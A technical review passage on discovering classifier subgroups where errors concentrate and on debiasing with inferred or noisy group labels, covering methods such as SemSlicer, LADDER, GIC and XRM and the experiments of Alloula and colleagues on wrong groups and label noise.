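Checking a description properly requires finding all the examples that fit it, including those the classifier gets right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, call finding these examples semantic slicing. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. A language model can recognise the connection in a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, which a keyword search would miss.

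SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups whose members were already known, in four collections of texts. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.6% for the best fully automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the questions. The automatic version found all seven groups on which a classifier did significantly worse than average, and wrongly flagged one other. Checking 6,000 comments against one description cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

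The false alarm concerned hate speech about gay people. The classifier's true accuracy on this group was 70.6%, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but its accuracy on the texts SemSlicer selected was 63.8%. SemSlicer's mistakes were probably related to the classifier's errors, because random mistakes would only have moved the measured accuracy towards the average.

Human labels aren't always a reliable standard either. Yang and colleagues reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had put in a group but the annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged there.

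Reading the matching examples can also show that the description needs to change. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women. A second run with new descriptions took seven minutes and produced slices that the researcher mostly agreed with.

### Language models as authors and checkers

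Language models can also write the descriptions, and they can compare far more examples than a person looking at 20 images. This matters most when the misclassified examples all lack the same thing. For example, a person looking at 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains may have no reason to think of drains.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) looks for what correctly classified images contain and misclassified images lack. It subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, then retrieves the sentences in captions or radiology reports that are closest to the difference. For pneumothorax, several of these sentences mentioned chest tubes. A language model uses the retrieved sentences to suggest attributes the classifier may depend on, and writes more sentences to test each attribute. LADDER then scores every image by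 its similarity to the test sentences and checks whether the classifier does worse on images with low scores.

This gave an accuracy of about 98% for pneumothorax patients with chest tubes and 31% for those without. But in the same paper's debiasing results, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on patients without tubes is 60.3%. The similarity scores may have exaggerated the gap by putting some patients in the wrong group. Ghosh and colleagues leave it to clinicians to validate the attributes before anyone uses them for debiasing.

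Automation can also produce more descriptions than anyone could check. In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a language model that can read images chooses attributes such as lighting or background clutter and tags every image, then an algorithm searches the combinations. For one network that distinguished five kinds of bear, this produced 1,086 slices with accuracy at least 20 points below average. A slice could have as few as ten images. If the network is right 78% of the time, about 5% of random ten-image slices would be that inaccurate by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors hardly affect a slice's average, but in a slice of ten, each image accounts for ten percentage points of accuracy.

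Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, check descriptions of a language model's weaknesses on a separate test set. Another language model picks the test questions that match a description, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". If the description is right, the tested model should have low accuracy on those questions. They point out that one competing method had an unfair advantage because it chose its descriptions with the same matching procedure used in the check. An auditor who uses one model both to write and to check descriptions could have the same problem, since any matching mistakes would occur in both steps.

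If too few real examples fit a description, researchers can generate more. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that describes an attribute an image model depends on, creates images with and without that attribute, and revises the description if the model's scores don't differ as expected. The researchers tested the agent on 130 models they had built with known dependencies, and its descriptions generally became more accurate with each round.

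They also built ten models that depended on two attributes. When a model needed both, such as a bench detector that required the bench to be wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded mainly to men, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding groups that nobody expects. Li and colleagues attribute this poorer performance to confirmation bias from the language model's prior knowledge. Generated images also can't show how often a problem occurs in real images.

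People can help identify groups without labelling every example. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have an annotator say whether selected errors belong to the same group. For several groups of toxic comments, the best methods reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the membership labels. This helps establish which errors belong together, but measuring the accuracy gap still requires correctly classified members of the group.

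Sample splitting also works for written descriptions. *Measurement Under Selection* compares the accuracy gaps of named properties with those of shuffled copies, then uses reserved data to check the properties that pass. In one audit of a language model, a property's gap fell from 36 points in the first half of the data to 5 in the second. But the procedure misses most real gaps of moderate size. In simulations with 80 examples in each half and ten candidate properties, it confirmed a true 15-point gap in only 8.7% of runs, and needed a gap of about 37 points to succeed in 80%.

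## Debiasing experiments with deliberately wrong groups

A slice can pass every test so far and still be a poor basis for debiasing if something else causes the gap. Alloula and colleagues studied this by debiasing classifiers with groups deliberately made to be correct, incorrect, too finely divided or partly mislabelled.

The setup imitates pneumothorax classifiers that performed differently for men and women because of chest drains. Each dataset has a class $Y$, a spurious attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$, all with two values. In the training data, $A$ indicates the correct class in 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. In the test data, it does so in half the examples for both values of $S$. $S$ alone gives no information about the class.

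Suppose a classifier looks only at $A$. On data like the training data, it gets 95% right where $S=0$ and 80% where $S=1$, a gap of 15 points. It gets 87.5% right for both values of $A$. An auditor would see a problem with $S$ and none with $A$, although $A$ causes all the errors.

The trained classifiers behaved much like this. The last two columns give the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, after ordinary training and on validation data with the same bias as the training data:

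| Dataset | Class $Y$ | Attribute $A$ | Attribute $S$ | Gap by $A$ | Gap by $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| CelebA faces | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 0.5 | 2.9 |

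The gap by $S$ is larger every time. On the unbiased X-rays the order reversed, with a gap of 22 points by pacemaker and 5 by sex, but an auditor would rarely have such data.

### What each grouping achieved

Alloula and colleagues tried up to 15 groupings with four debiasing methods: group DRO, resampling, domain-independent learning, and conditional learning of fair representations (CFair). Domain-independent learning gives each group its own final layer on a shared network. CFair trains the network to represent examples of the same class alike, regardless of group. They report training 306 models in total, though running every combination three times, as they describe, would take more than 600.

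Grouping by $S$ made performance on the unbiased test data worse for 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. The paper describes "the remaining 4" as unaffected, which leaves two unaccounted for. The largest drop was 0.14 in AUC, with CFair on the digits.

The next table averages group DRO and resampling over the four datasets. It shows accuracy on whichever $S$ group did worse, and the gap between the two $S$ groups in percentage points:

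| Groups used for debiasing | Worst accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| $A$ | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| $A$ and $Y$, half the labels corrupted | 74.1% | 5.6 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by $A$ and $Y$, with or without $S$, therefore helped the worse $S$ group most. Even with half the labels corrupted, grouping by $A$ and $Y$ did better than grouping by $S$ with correct labels.

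These averages are weaker evidence that grouping by $S$ does harm. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is well within one standard deviation (about 2.5 points for both figures). Each value of $S$ already covers half the training data, so resampling by $S$ draws examples in the same proportions as ordinary training. The averages do show that the group with the visible gap was no more useful than a random one.

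Grouping by $A$ alone had no effect on these two methods because each value of $A$ also covers half the data. They need the combination of $A$ and $Y$ to find the examples where $A$ points to the wrong class. Domain-independent learning and CFair already treat the classes separately within each group, so $A$ alone can be enough. On the X-rays, grouping by $A$ alone raised the AUC of domain-independent learning by 0.07.

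Alloula and colleagues found that randomly splitting each of the right groups (the combinations of $A$ and $Y$) in two barely changed performance. On CivilComments, using finer real groups, such as comments that mention men instead of any gender, also made no significant difference. If this holds for pseudo-groups, a detector that returns too many slices does less damage than one that merges groups.

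The choice of groups also matters when they are used only to select a model. Alloula and colleagues used different groupings to choose settings for Just Train Twice on validation data. On the X-rays, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.740. Just Train Twice reached 0.791 when they selected either by $A$ and $Y$ or by $S$, but only 0.682 when they selected by all three attributes, the best grouping for training. These results therefore don't follow the pattern for training. The rarest combination makes up 1.25% of a collection of 3,225 X-rays, so worst-group accuracy was probably measured on a handful of images.

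### Rebuilding the unbiased distribution

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by asking whether reweighting the groups can turn the biased training data into the unbiased test data. Giving a group more weight increases its share of the training data, but doesn't change the mix of examples inside it. With $S$ as the grouping, $A$ predicts the correct class 95% of the time in one group and 80% in the other. No weights can bring the overall figure below 80%, but in the test data it is 50%.

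They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. There are eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$, each equally common in the test data. If $p_j$ is the share of training draws that combination $j$ receives after reweighting, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j},$$

which is zero if all eight shares are equal. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its published values match this formula. The printed version would give 0.344 and 0.098 in place of 0.527 and 0.113, and the same conclusion.)

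The table below gives the shares for one class. The other class has the same shares, so each row adds up to 50%. "Right" and "wrong" describe the class that $A$ points to.

| Resampling by | $S=0$, right | $S=0$, wrong | $S=1$, right | $S=1$, wrong | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.75% | 1.25% | 20% | 5% | 0.527 |
| $S$ | 23.75% | 1.25% | 20% | 5% | 0.527 |
| $A$ and $Y$, half corrupted | 18.7% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 0.189 |
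| $A$ and $Y$ | 13.6% | 5% | 11.4% | 20% | 0.113 |
| $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |

For the training data, the four logarithms are −0.642, 2.303, −0.470 and 0.916, and their average is 0.527. Most of this comes from the rarest combination, which would have to be ten times as common for the four shares to be equal. Resampling by $S$ leaves all four shares unchanged. Group DRO could give the two values of $S$ unequal weights, but that would only increase $D$.

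Resampling by $A$ and $Y$ multiplies both kinds of minority example by four, raising their combined share of the data from 12.5% to 50%. The average logarithm falls to 0.113, but it doesn't reach zero because most minority examples have $S=1$. After resampling, $A$ still predicts the correct class in 73% of the examples with $S=0$, but in only 36% of those with $S=1$. Adding $S$ to the grouping removes this imbalance, which is consistent with the slightly better results for all three attributes.

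The divergence also limits how much worse a classifier can do on the test data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{test}}\le\text{error}_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{D/2}.$$

At $D=0.527$, the bound allows an extra 51 percentage points of error, which is no guarantee for a two-class problem. At $D=0.113$, it allows 24 points. The bound is too loose to predict a classifier's accuracy, but the divergence ranked the groupings fairly well. Its absolute correlation with test AUC was between 0.73 and 0.97, depending on the dataset and method.

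That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects the difference between groupings that use $A$ and $Y$ together and groupings that don't. Six of the 15 groupings have a divergence of 0.527, and the other nine lie between 0 and 0.189. The pattern held on digits with a weaker bias, where $A$ pointed to the correct class 77.5% of the time overall.

Computing the divergence for a real detector's slices requires knowing $A$ and the unbiased distribution. Even without computing it, it is useful to ask before debiasing whether the examples inside a slice differ from the rest in the way that causes the errors. Alloula and colleagues advise against debiasing when the cause of the gap is unknown. However, their experiments cover only spurious correlations, and a classifier may also do badly on a group because the training data contain too few examples of it.

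### When more data from a group don't help

Collecting more examples from a group doesn't always help that group either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of a fixed size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In a collection of skin images from several sources, the classifier was almost 10% less accurate on one source if it had trained on no images from that source. In a collection of chest X-rays, the classifier did equally well on older patients whether it had trained only on them or only on other patients.

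Neither low accuracy nor rarity predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some of the groups with the worst initial results barely improved. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, but training on more of their images did not reduce the loss.

The benefit did correlate with how far apart the two groups were in the pretrained network's features. If patients with and without a device have nearly the same features within each class, a new last layer can't treat them very differently, whatever the mix of training data. This may favour detectors that cluster a network's features, since they tend to find groups that the network separates. But even when separation makes a group's share of the training data matter, the group isn't necessarily the cause of the errors.

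### Random errors in the group labels

Other experiments start with the right groups and corrupt some of the labels. Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO and resampling lost accuracy once more than 10% of the labels for $A$ and $Y$ were wrong, but stayed more accurate than ordinary training even at 50%. Resampling still helps at that level because it raises minority examples from 12.5% of the data to 31% (see the table of shares). Domain-independent learning was more sensitive to wrong labels, and on several datasets it lost its advantage when only a few were wrong.

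Alloula and colleagues drew the wrong labels in proportion to the original group sizes, so few majority examples ended up in the small groups. Even at 50% noise, about 53% of the examples in each small group belonged there.

Flipping labels does more damage. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, retrained the last layer of a network with extra weight on small groups, after flipping each example's spurious attribute with a fixed probability. The class labels stayed correct. These are the worst-group accuracies:

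| Dataset | No weighting | Weighting by class only | Correct groups | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 73.9% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.9% |

CivilComments and Waterbirds are poor tests of whether debiasing tolerates noisy group labels. Results on both appear unaffected by the noise, but weighting by class alone, which needs no group labels, already does as well as weighting by the correct groups. For Waterbirds, Stromberg and colleagues retrained on images in which the two backgrounds were equally common within each class, so there was no imbalance for the group labels to correct.

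On MultiNLI, flipping 10% of the labels removed about 90% of the gain. On CelebA, the method at 20% noise kept most of its lead over no weighting, but its lead over weighting by class fell from 12 points with correct groups to 5.

Group sizes explain much of this. The CelebA retraining data contained about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves about 82 of the men in their group and adds 144 women, so the group's precision is 36%. The rarest MultiNLI group was even smaller relative to its counterpart, so the same noise reduces its precision to 17%. At 20% noise, the precision for blond men falls to 20%, although recall is still 80%.

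Stromberg and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of the features, that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as the flipping rate rises, until at 50% it equals that of ordinary training. If two minority groups each make up 2% of the data, balancing with correct labels raises each to 25%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the minority groups look larger than they are, so balancing raises each to only about 7%.

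The damage also depended on the data in the other noise experiments. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) randomly flipped group labels in three tabular datasets, and the existing methods it tested became less fair as the noise increased. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) studied dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images, here ten per class. Its method, COBRA, gives every group equal weight in determining what the synthetic images should resemble.

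They then gave some training images a wrong group label. The figures show the largest difference between groups in accuracy on any one class, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Ordinary distillation | COBRA, correct labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured backgrounds | 100.0 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR10-S (colour and greyscale photographs) | 56.3 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
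| BFFHQ (faces) | 44.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 38.5 |

On the faces, making 10% of the group labels wrong removed about a third of the improvement and lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 63.7%, below the 65.1% of ordinary distillation. The digits have ten groups, so even at 50% noise the correct group is by far the most likely label for any image.

The other two datasets have only two groups, so when half the labels are wrong, the labels give no information about the true groups. Yet the gap on CIFAR10-S was still 19 points smaller than with ordinary distillation. This benefit must come from something other than knowing the groups, presumably another part of the procedure, so the results probably overstate how well COBRA tolerates wrong labels.

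### Errors that follow the classifier's mistakes

All these experiments add errors to the groups without regard to which examples the classifier gets wrong, whereas many detectors choose examples because the classifier gets them wrong. A debiasing method that tolerates random errors may therefore not tolerate a detector's errors, even at the same precision and recall.

One difference between random flips and a detector that selects misclassified examples is which examples they wrongly add to the minority group. Random flips add typical majority examples, such as pictures of ordinary blond women. Showing a network more of these wastes some effort but teaches it nothing false. The detector adds mislabelled examples instead. The divergence of Alloula and colleagues would be the same in both cases, because it counts only how many examples fall into each combination of $Y$, $S$ and $A$.

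It also matters which minority examples a detector misses. In the training data of Alloula and colleagues, a detector could flag 80% of the minority examples and nothing else. If the 20% it misses are random, resampling by class and flag gives a divergence of 0.114, almost as good as with perfect labels. But exactly 20% of the minority examples have $S=0$, and a clustering-based detector might miss all of them because they are so few. Precision would still be 100% and recall 80%, but the divergence would be 0.565, higher than with no debiasing. The divergence rises sharply when a combination is nearly empty, so the classifier might not really do worse than before. Still, the group that most needed help would get even less weight than in ordinary training.

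Some direct evidence suggests that structured errors do more damage than random ones. Moslemi and colleagues hid the group labels of 25% of the training images, clustered all images by their pixels, and gave each unlabelled image the most common known label in its cluster, so at most a quarter of the labels could be wrong. The gap was 34.6 points on the faces and 43.5 on CIFAR10-S, compared with 28.1 and 31.5 when 20% of the labels were wrong at random. On CIFAR10-S, the filled-in labels did worse than labels with 50% random errors. Images in one cluster look alike, so their wrong labels don't average out.

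Those errors depended on the images' appearance, not on the classifier's mistakes. The closest test of errors that depend on mistakes is a census experiment by Awasthi and colleagues. They gave wrong group labels only to misclassified people, and unfairness rose sharply. For class labels, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority groups and none elsewhere, a challenge it calls "previously overlooked".

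A similar test for group labels could start from the correct groups and move the majority examples with the highest loss into the minority group. Comparing the result with that of random flips at the same precision and recall would show how much of the damage depends on which examples are in the wrong group, rather than how many.

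## Debiasing experiments with groups found by a detector

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports which Waterbirds examples a detector flagged in each true group and how accurate the retrained classifier was on each group. Seeing how a real detector's errors affect debiasing requires both.

Kumar trains a network normally until it fits its training images, then blurs every image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The blur spans 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, so it destroys fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colours. Kumar reasons that the network classifies most images by one shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions individually, so blurring should change the memorised predictions more easily. Unlike Just Train Twice, this test doesn't require stopping the first network's training at the right moment.

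The flags divide each class into two pseudo-groups. Kumar then retrains the network with resampling, so that all four pseudo-groups appear equally often. The last three columns show test accuracy:

| Group | Training images | Flagged | Ordinary training | Pseudo-groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
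| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The detector's recall for minority examples was 70.4% and its precision was 36.6%. Debiasing with the pseudo-groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain from using the true groups, which raised it to 85.8%. These results come from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar tried only one blur size.

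The test may also work for a less general reason. Blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colours of forest and water, so the test could be picking out images that the network classifies by the bird. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as a chest drain, blurring might remove that feature and cause the test to flag the majority instead.

### What the errors do to the weights

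The flagged landbirds number about 386, of which 130 are on water. Their pseudo-group receives a quarter of all draws, and so does the pseudo-group of unflagged landbirds, which contains the other 54 landbirds on water. The share of draws that show a landbird on water is therefore

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{130}{386}+\frac14\cdot\frac{54}{3{,}296}\approx 8.8\%.$$

The same calculation for every group gives:

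| Group | Original data | Balanced by class only | Balanced by pseudo-group | Balanced by true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 47.5% | 41.2% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 13.2% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 47.5% | 36.8% | 25% |

Judging by the weights, precision seems to matter more than recall for this kind of resampling. Kumar argues the reverse, because showing the network a few extra majority images does little harm, whereas leaving out a minority image does more. If the detector had found every minority example but made the same false alarms, landbirds on water would have received only 10.5% of the draws and waterbirds on land 15.1%. If it had made no false alarms but still missed 30% of the minority examples, each group would have received slightly over 25%.

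The accuracies support the same conclusion. Recall was nearly equal in the two minority groups, but precision was 34% among the flagged landbirds and 51% among the flagged waterbirds. Accuracy rose by 3.2 of a possible 11.9 points for landbirds on water and by 23.5 of a possible 28.5 for waterbirds on land.

Two groups in one run are too few to settle the question, especially since balancing the classes also shifts draws from landbirds to waterbirds. Low recall also has drawbacks that the shares don't measure. When fewer images fill the same quarter of the draws, the network trains on less varied images, and the missed images may all be of one kind.

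Kumar didn't test balancing by class alone, so some of the gain could come from that, though probably not much. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) got 66.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from resampling by class, compared with 66.4% from ordinary training.

The effect of a detector's errors also depends on the correction method. Repeating Kumar's flagged images 100 times, as Just Train Twice does, would make landbirds on water 26% of the training examples and waterbirds on land only 8%. This would reverse the order of the two minority groups, even though the detector's precision and recall would stay the same.

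### The same groups in different corrections

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compared three detectors by passing their groups to four corrections. Their own detector, GIC, needs a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. It looks for an attribute that predicts the class well in the training data but has a different relation to the class in the second dataset. One of the corrections, mixup, trains on blends of two images, for example a blond man and a blond woman. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then CelebA:

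| Groups from | Group DRO | Subsampling | Repeating flagged examples | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of an ordinary network | 75.6% / 77.2% | 79.4% / 78.5% | 83.8% / 81.5% | 82.1% / 80.6% |
| Environment inference | 77.2% / 81.7% | 81.9% / 82.8% | 81.3% / 84.8% | 85.7% / 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2% / 82.1% | 83.5% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 87.2% | 86.3% / 89.4% |

GIC's groups did best with every correction. But on Waterbirds the choice of correction mattered more than the choice of detector. Switching detectors changed the result by at most 4.6 points, while switching corrections changed it by as much as 8.5.

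No single correction is always best for inferred groups. Group DRO did worst in most of these comparisons, but Pezeshki and colleagues got their best Waterbirds result with it. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which tested corrections on the same inferred groups, a form of resampling beat group DRO by 4 points and repeating flagged examples by 5.4 points.

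Among the misclassified CelebA examples that Han and Zou describe, 91.7% were women with short hair whom GIC labeled as men, and the rest were men with long hair. They expect such mistakes to harm resampling, because many blond women end up in the inferred group of blond men. They think the mistakes may help mixup, because blending in a short-haired woman weakens the link between blond hair and long hair more than blending in a long-haired man does.

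But the evidence that wrong groups can be better than true ones is weak. GIC with mixup beat mixup with the true groups on only one of four datasets, CelebA, by 89.4% to 89.3%. On Waterbirds it scored 3 points lower.

### When the class labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* flipped some class labels at random in the training data and compared four methods. One is automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023). AFR trains an ordinary network on part of the data, then refits its last layer on the rest, with more weight on the examples that the network handles badly. Another method first corrects suspicious labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. POTER, the paper's own method, gives more weight to training examples that resemble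 minority examples of the same class in a small validation set. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, then CelebA:

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3% / 80.9% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.2% / 67.7% | 52.9% / 58.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% / 89.3% | 72.9% / 66.9% | 54.3% / 59.5% | 52.2% / 54.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.0% / 83.9% | 82.4% / 80.0% | 74.7% / 78.1% | 68.9% / 70.2% |
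| POTER | 90.9% / 90.4% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 87.9% / 82.8% | 85.3% / 78.2% |

At 30% label noise, AFR and group DRO did little better than chance on the worst Waterbirds group. Most of AFR's drop in accuracy came with the first 10% of noise. These results fit the earlier calculation for a classifier that follows the background, where only 11% of apparent errors at 30% noise would be correctly labelled minority examples.

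A detector can't explain group DRO's fall, because group DRO had group labels for the training data. A wrong group label only changes how much an image counts, but a wrong class label trains the network towards the wrong answer, and group DRO concentrates on high losses. On CelebA, group DRO fell 30 points when 20% of the class labels were flipped, while last-layer retraining fell about 7 points when Stromberg and colleagues flipped 20% of the sex labels. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

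Noise in the class labels can also corrupt the groups, since Waterbirds groups combine the class with the background. If someone flips 30% of the class labels before forming the groups, the group of waterbirds on land will contain about 1,049 landbirds and only 39 of the 56 real waterbirds on land, so 96% of it will be mislabeled.

Label noise that affects only minority groups can be even worse. When the share of mislabelled minority examples in Waterbirds rose from 10% to 60%, the nearest-neighbour method dropped from 88.1% to 7.5%. Once more than half of these examples are mislabelled, an example's neighbours will usually outvote its label when that label is correct. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60% noise, but its validation set had correct class labels and group labels, which a user of a detector may not have.

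### Group labels in model selection

Just Train Twice trains without group labels but, like many such methods, needs them for tuning. In published results collected by Pezeshki and colleagues, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA when the validation data had no group labels. Ordinary training reached 54.3% on CelebA in their own experiments, so a user who tuned Just Train Twice without group labels might have done better with ordinary training.

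Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, argue that such methods still depend on group labels. Ordinary training reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with group labels in validation, but only 72.6% and 47.2% without them. Just Train Twice, which also used group labels in validation, scored 86.0% and 81.1%. Its advantage over ordinary training selected the same way shrinks to 3 points on CelebA and disappears on Waterbirds.

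These figures come from different papers, which tried different settings. A selection rule can only help if one of the candidate models is good. In the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues, using group labels to choose an ordinary network made no difference on Waterbirds and a difference of less than one point on CelebA.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) already called group-labelled tuning data critical for methods that train without group labels. Han and Zou list GIC among the methods that don't require group labels, but they choose its number of training epochs by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that three of the four debiasing studies it examined didn't specify how they had chosen their settings. The fourth had balanced its validation set, which requires group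 labels.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels more heavily. It splits the training data at the median of a score that measures how well each example fits its class, and uses the two halves to train a network without group labels. It then uses a group-labelled validation set to keep track of promising networks, fit a new last layer for each, tune that layer and choose the final model. It reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 92.9% by refitting the last layer of an ordinary network.

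One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons separates the effect of the inferred groups from that of refitting the last layer. They computed the score either from the network they were training or from a separate, fixed one. Before they refitted the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the score from the network being trained and 69.0% with the score from the fixed network. After refitting, which requires group labels, the figures were 90.3% and 90.6%. Better inferred groups therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points when no group labels were used, but gave no improvement when there were enough labels to refit the last layer.

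CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, is designed for hospitals whose records lack details such as age, sex or image quality. It predicts these attributes from the images and uses a small set of labelled patients to correct the predicted probabilities. When CAPRA trains its own classifier, it takes the versions whose validation accuracy is close to the best and chooses the one that does best on its worst patient group in the same labelled set. Because CAPRA uses the same labels to correct the probabilities and to choose the classifier, its results on that set may look too good. It keeps its external test data separate from both steps.

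CAPRA's groups can also be passed to other debiasing methods. The changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Debiasing method | Retina photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with proxy groups | +18.4 | +12.7 | +13.3 |
| Just Train Twice | +12.9 | +13.4 | +5.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | +4.7 | +1.2 | −3.2 |

On chest X-rays, last-layer retraining reached 77.7% without CAPRA, higher than any method in the paper's comparison reached with it. Inferred groups can therefore give large gains over a weak starting point without producing the best classifier.

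### Results without any group labels

Some methods use no group labels at any stage and still do well. The table compares three of them with ordinary training in the same paper:

| Method | How the researchers set it | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | Number of flipped labels, then inferred groups in the validation data | 66.4% → 88.1% | 54.3% → 89.1% |
| Auto-D3M | Fixed in advance | 57.9% → 81.0% | 45.9% → 83.8% |
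| uLA | Accuracy on groups inferred from a biased classifier | 72.6% → 86.1% | 47.2% → 86.5% |

XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, is the strongest evidence that debiasing can work without group labels. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM tends to replace the example's label with that network's prediction, so both networks increasingly rely on the shortcut. XRM puts an example in the minority pseudo-group if either network's prediction differs from the example's original label.

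Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that produce the pair of networks with the most changed labels. They then use the two networks to sort the validation data into pseudo-groups as well, and choose the final classifier with the highest accuracy on its worst pseudo-group. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO averaged 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human labels. The results cover ten runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this field.

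XRM's groups come closest to matching the performance of human labels when used with group DRO. On Waterbirds, resampling reached 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with human labels, while subsampling reached 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human labels. On CivilComments, subsampling fell from 71.1% with human labels to 44.6% with XRM's groups. On MultiNLI, subsampling did much better with XRM's groups (72.0%) than with human labels (52.4%), possibly because the smallest human-labelled group is so rare that subsampling discards most of the data.

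Recorded labels can also define the wrong groups for debiasing. On one version of Colored MNIST, group DRO scored 10.1% with the recorded environments and 69.7% with XRM's groups, probably because colour predicts the class in both recorded environments, so reweighting them can't remove the shortcut. Alloula and colleagues found the same problem when they grouped by an attribute that didn't cause the errors.

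The impossibility results apply to XRM too. When Pezeshki and colleagues made digit shape the valid feature, XRM with group DRO scored 71% and ordinary training 37%. When they made colour valid, with the same mixture of training data, XRM scored 40% and ordinary training 75%. The number of changed labels is the same in both cases, so users can't tell from it whether XRM will help or hurt. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend XRM when the user wants the classifier to ignore whatever it learns fastest.

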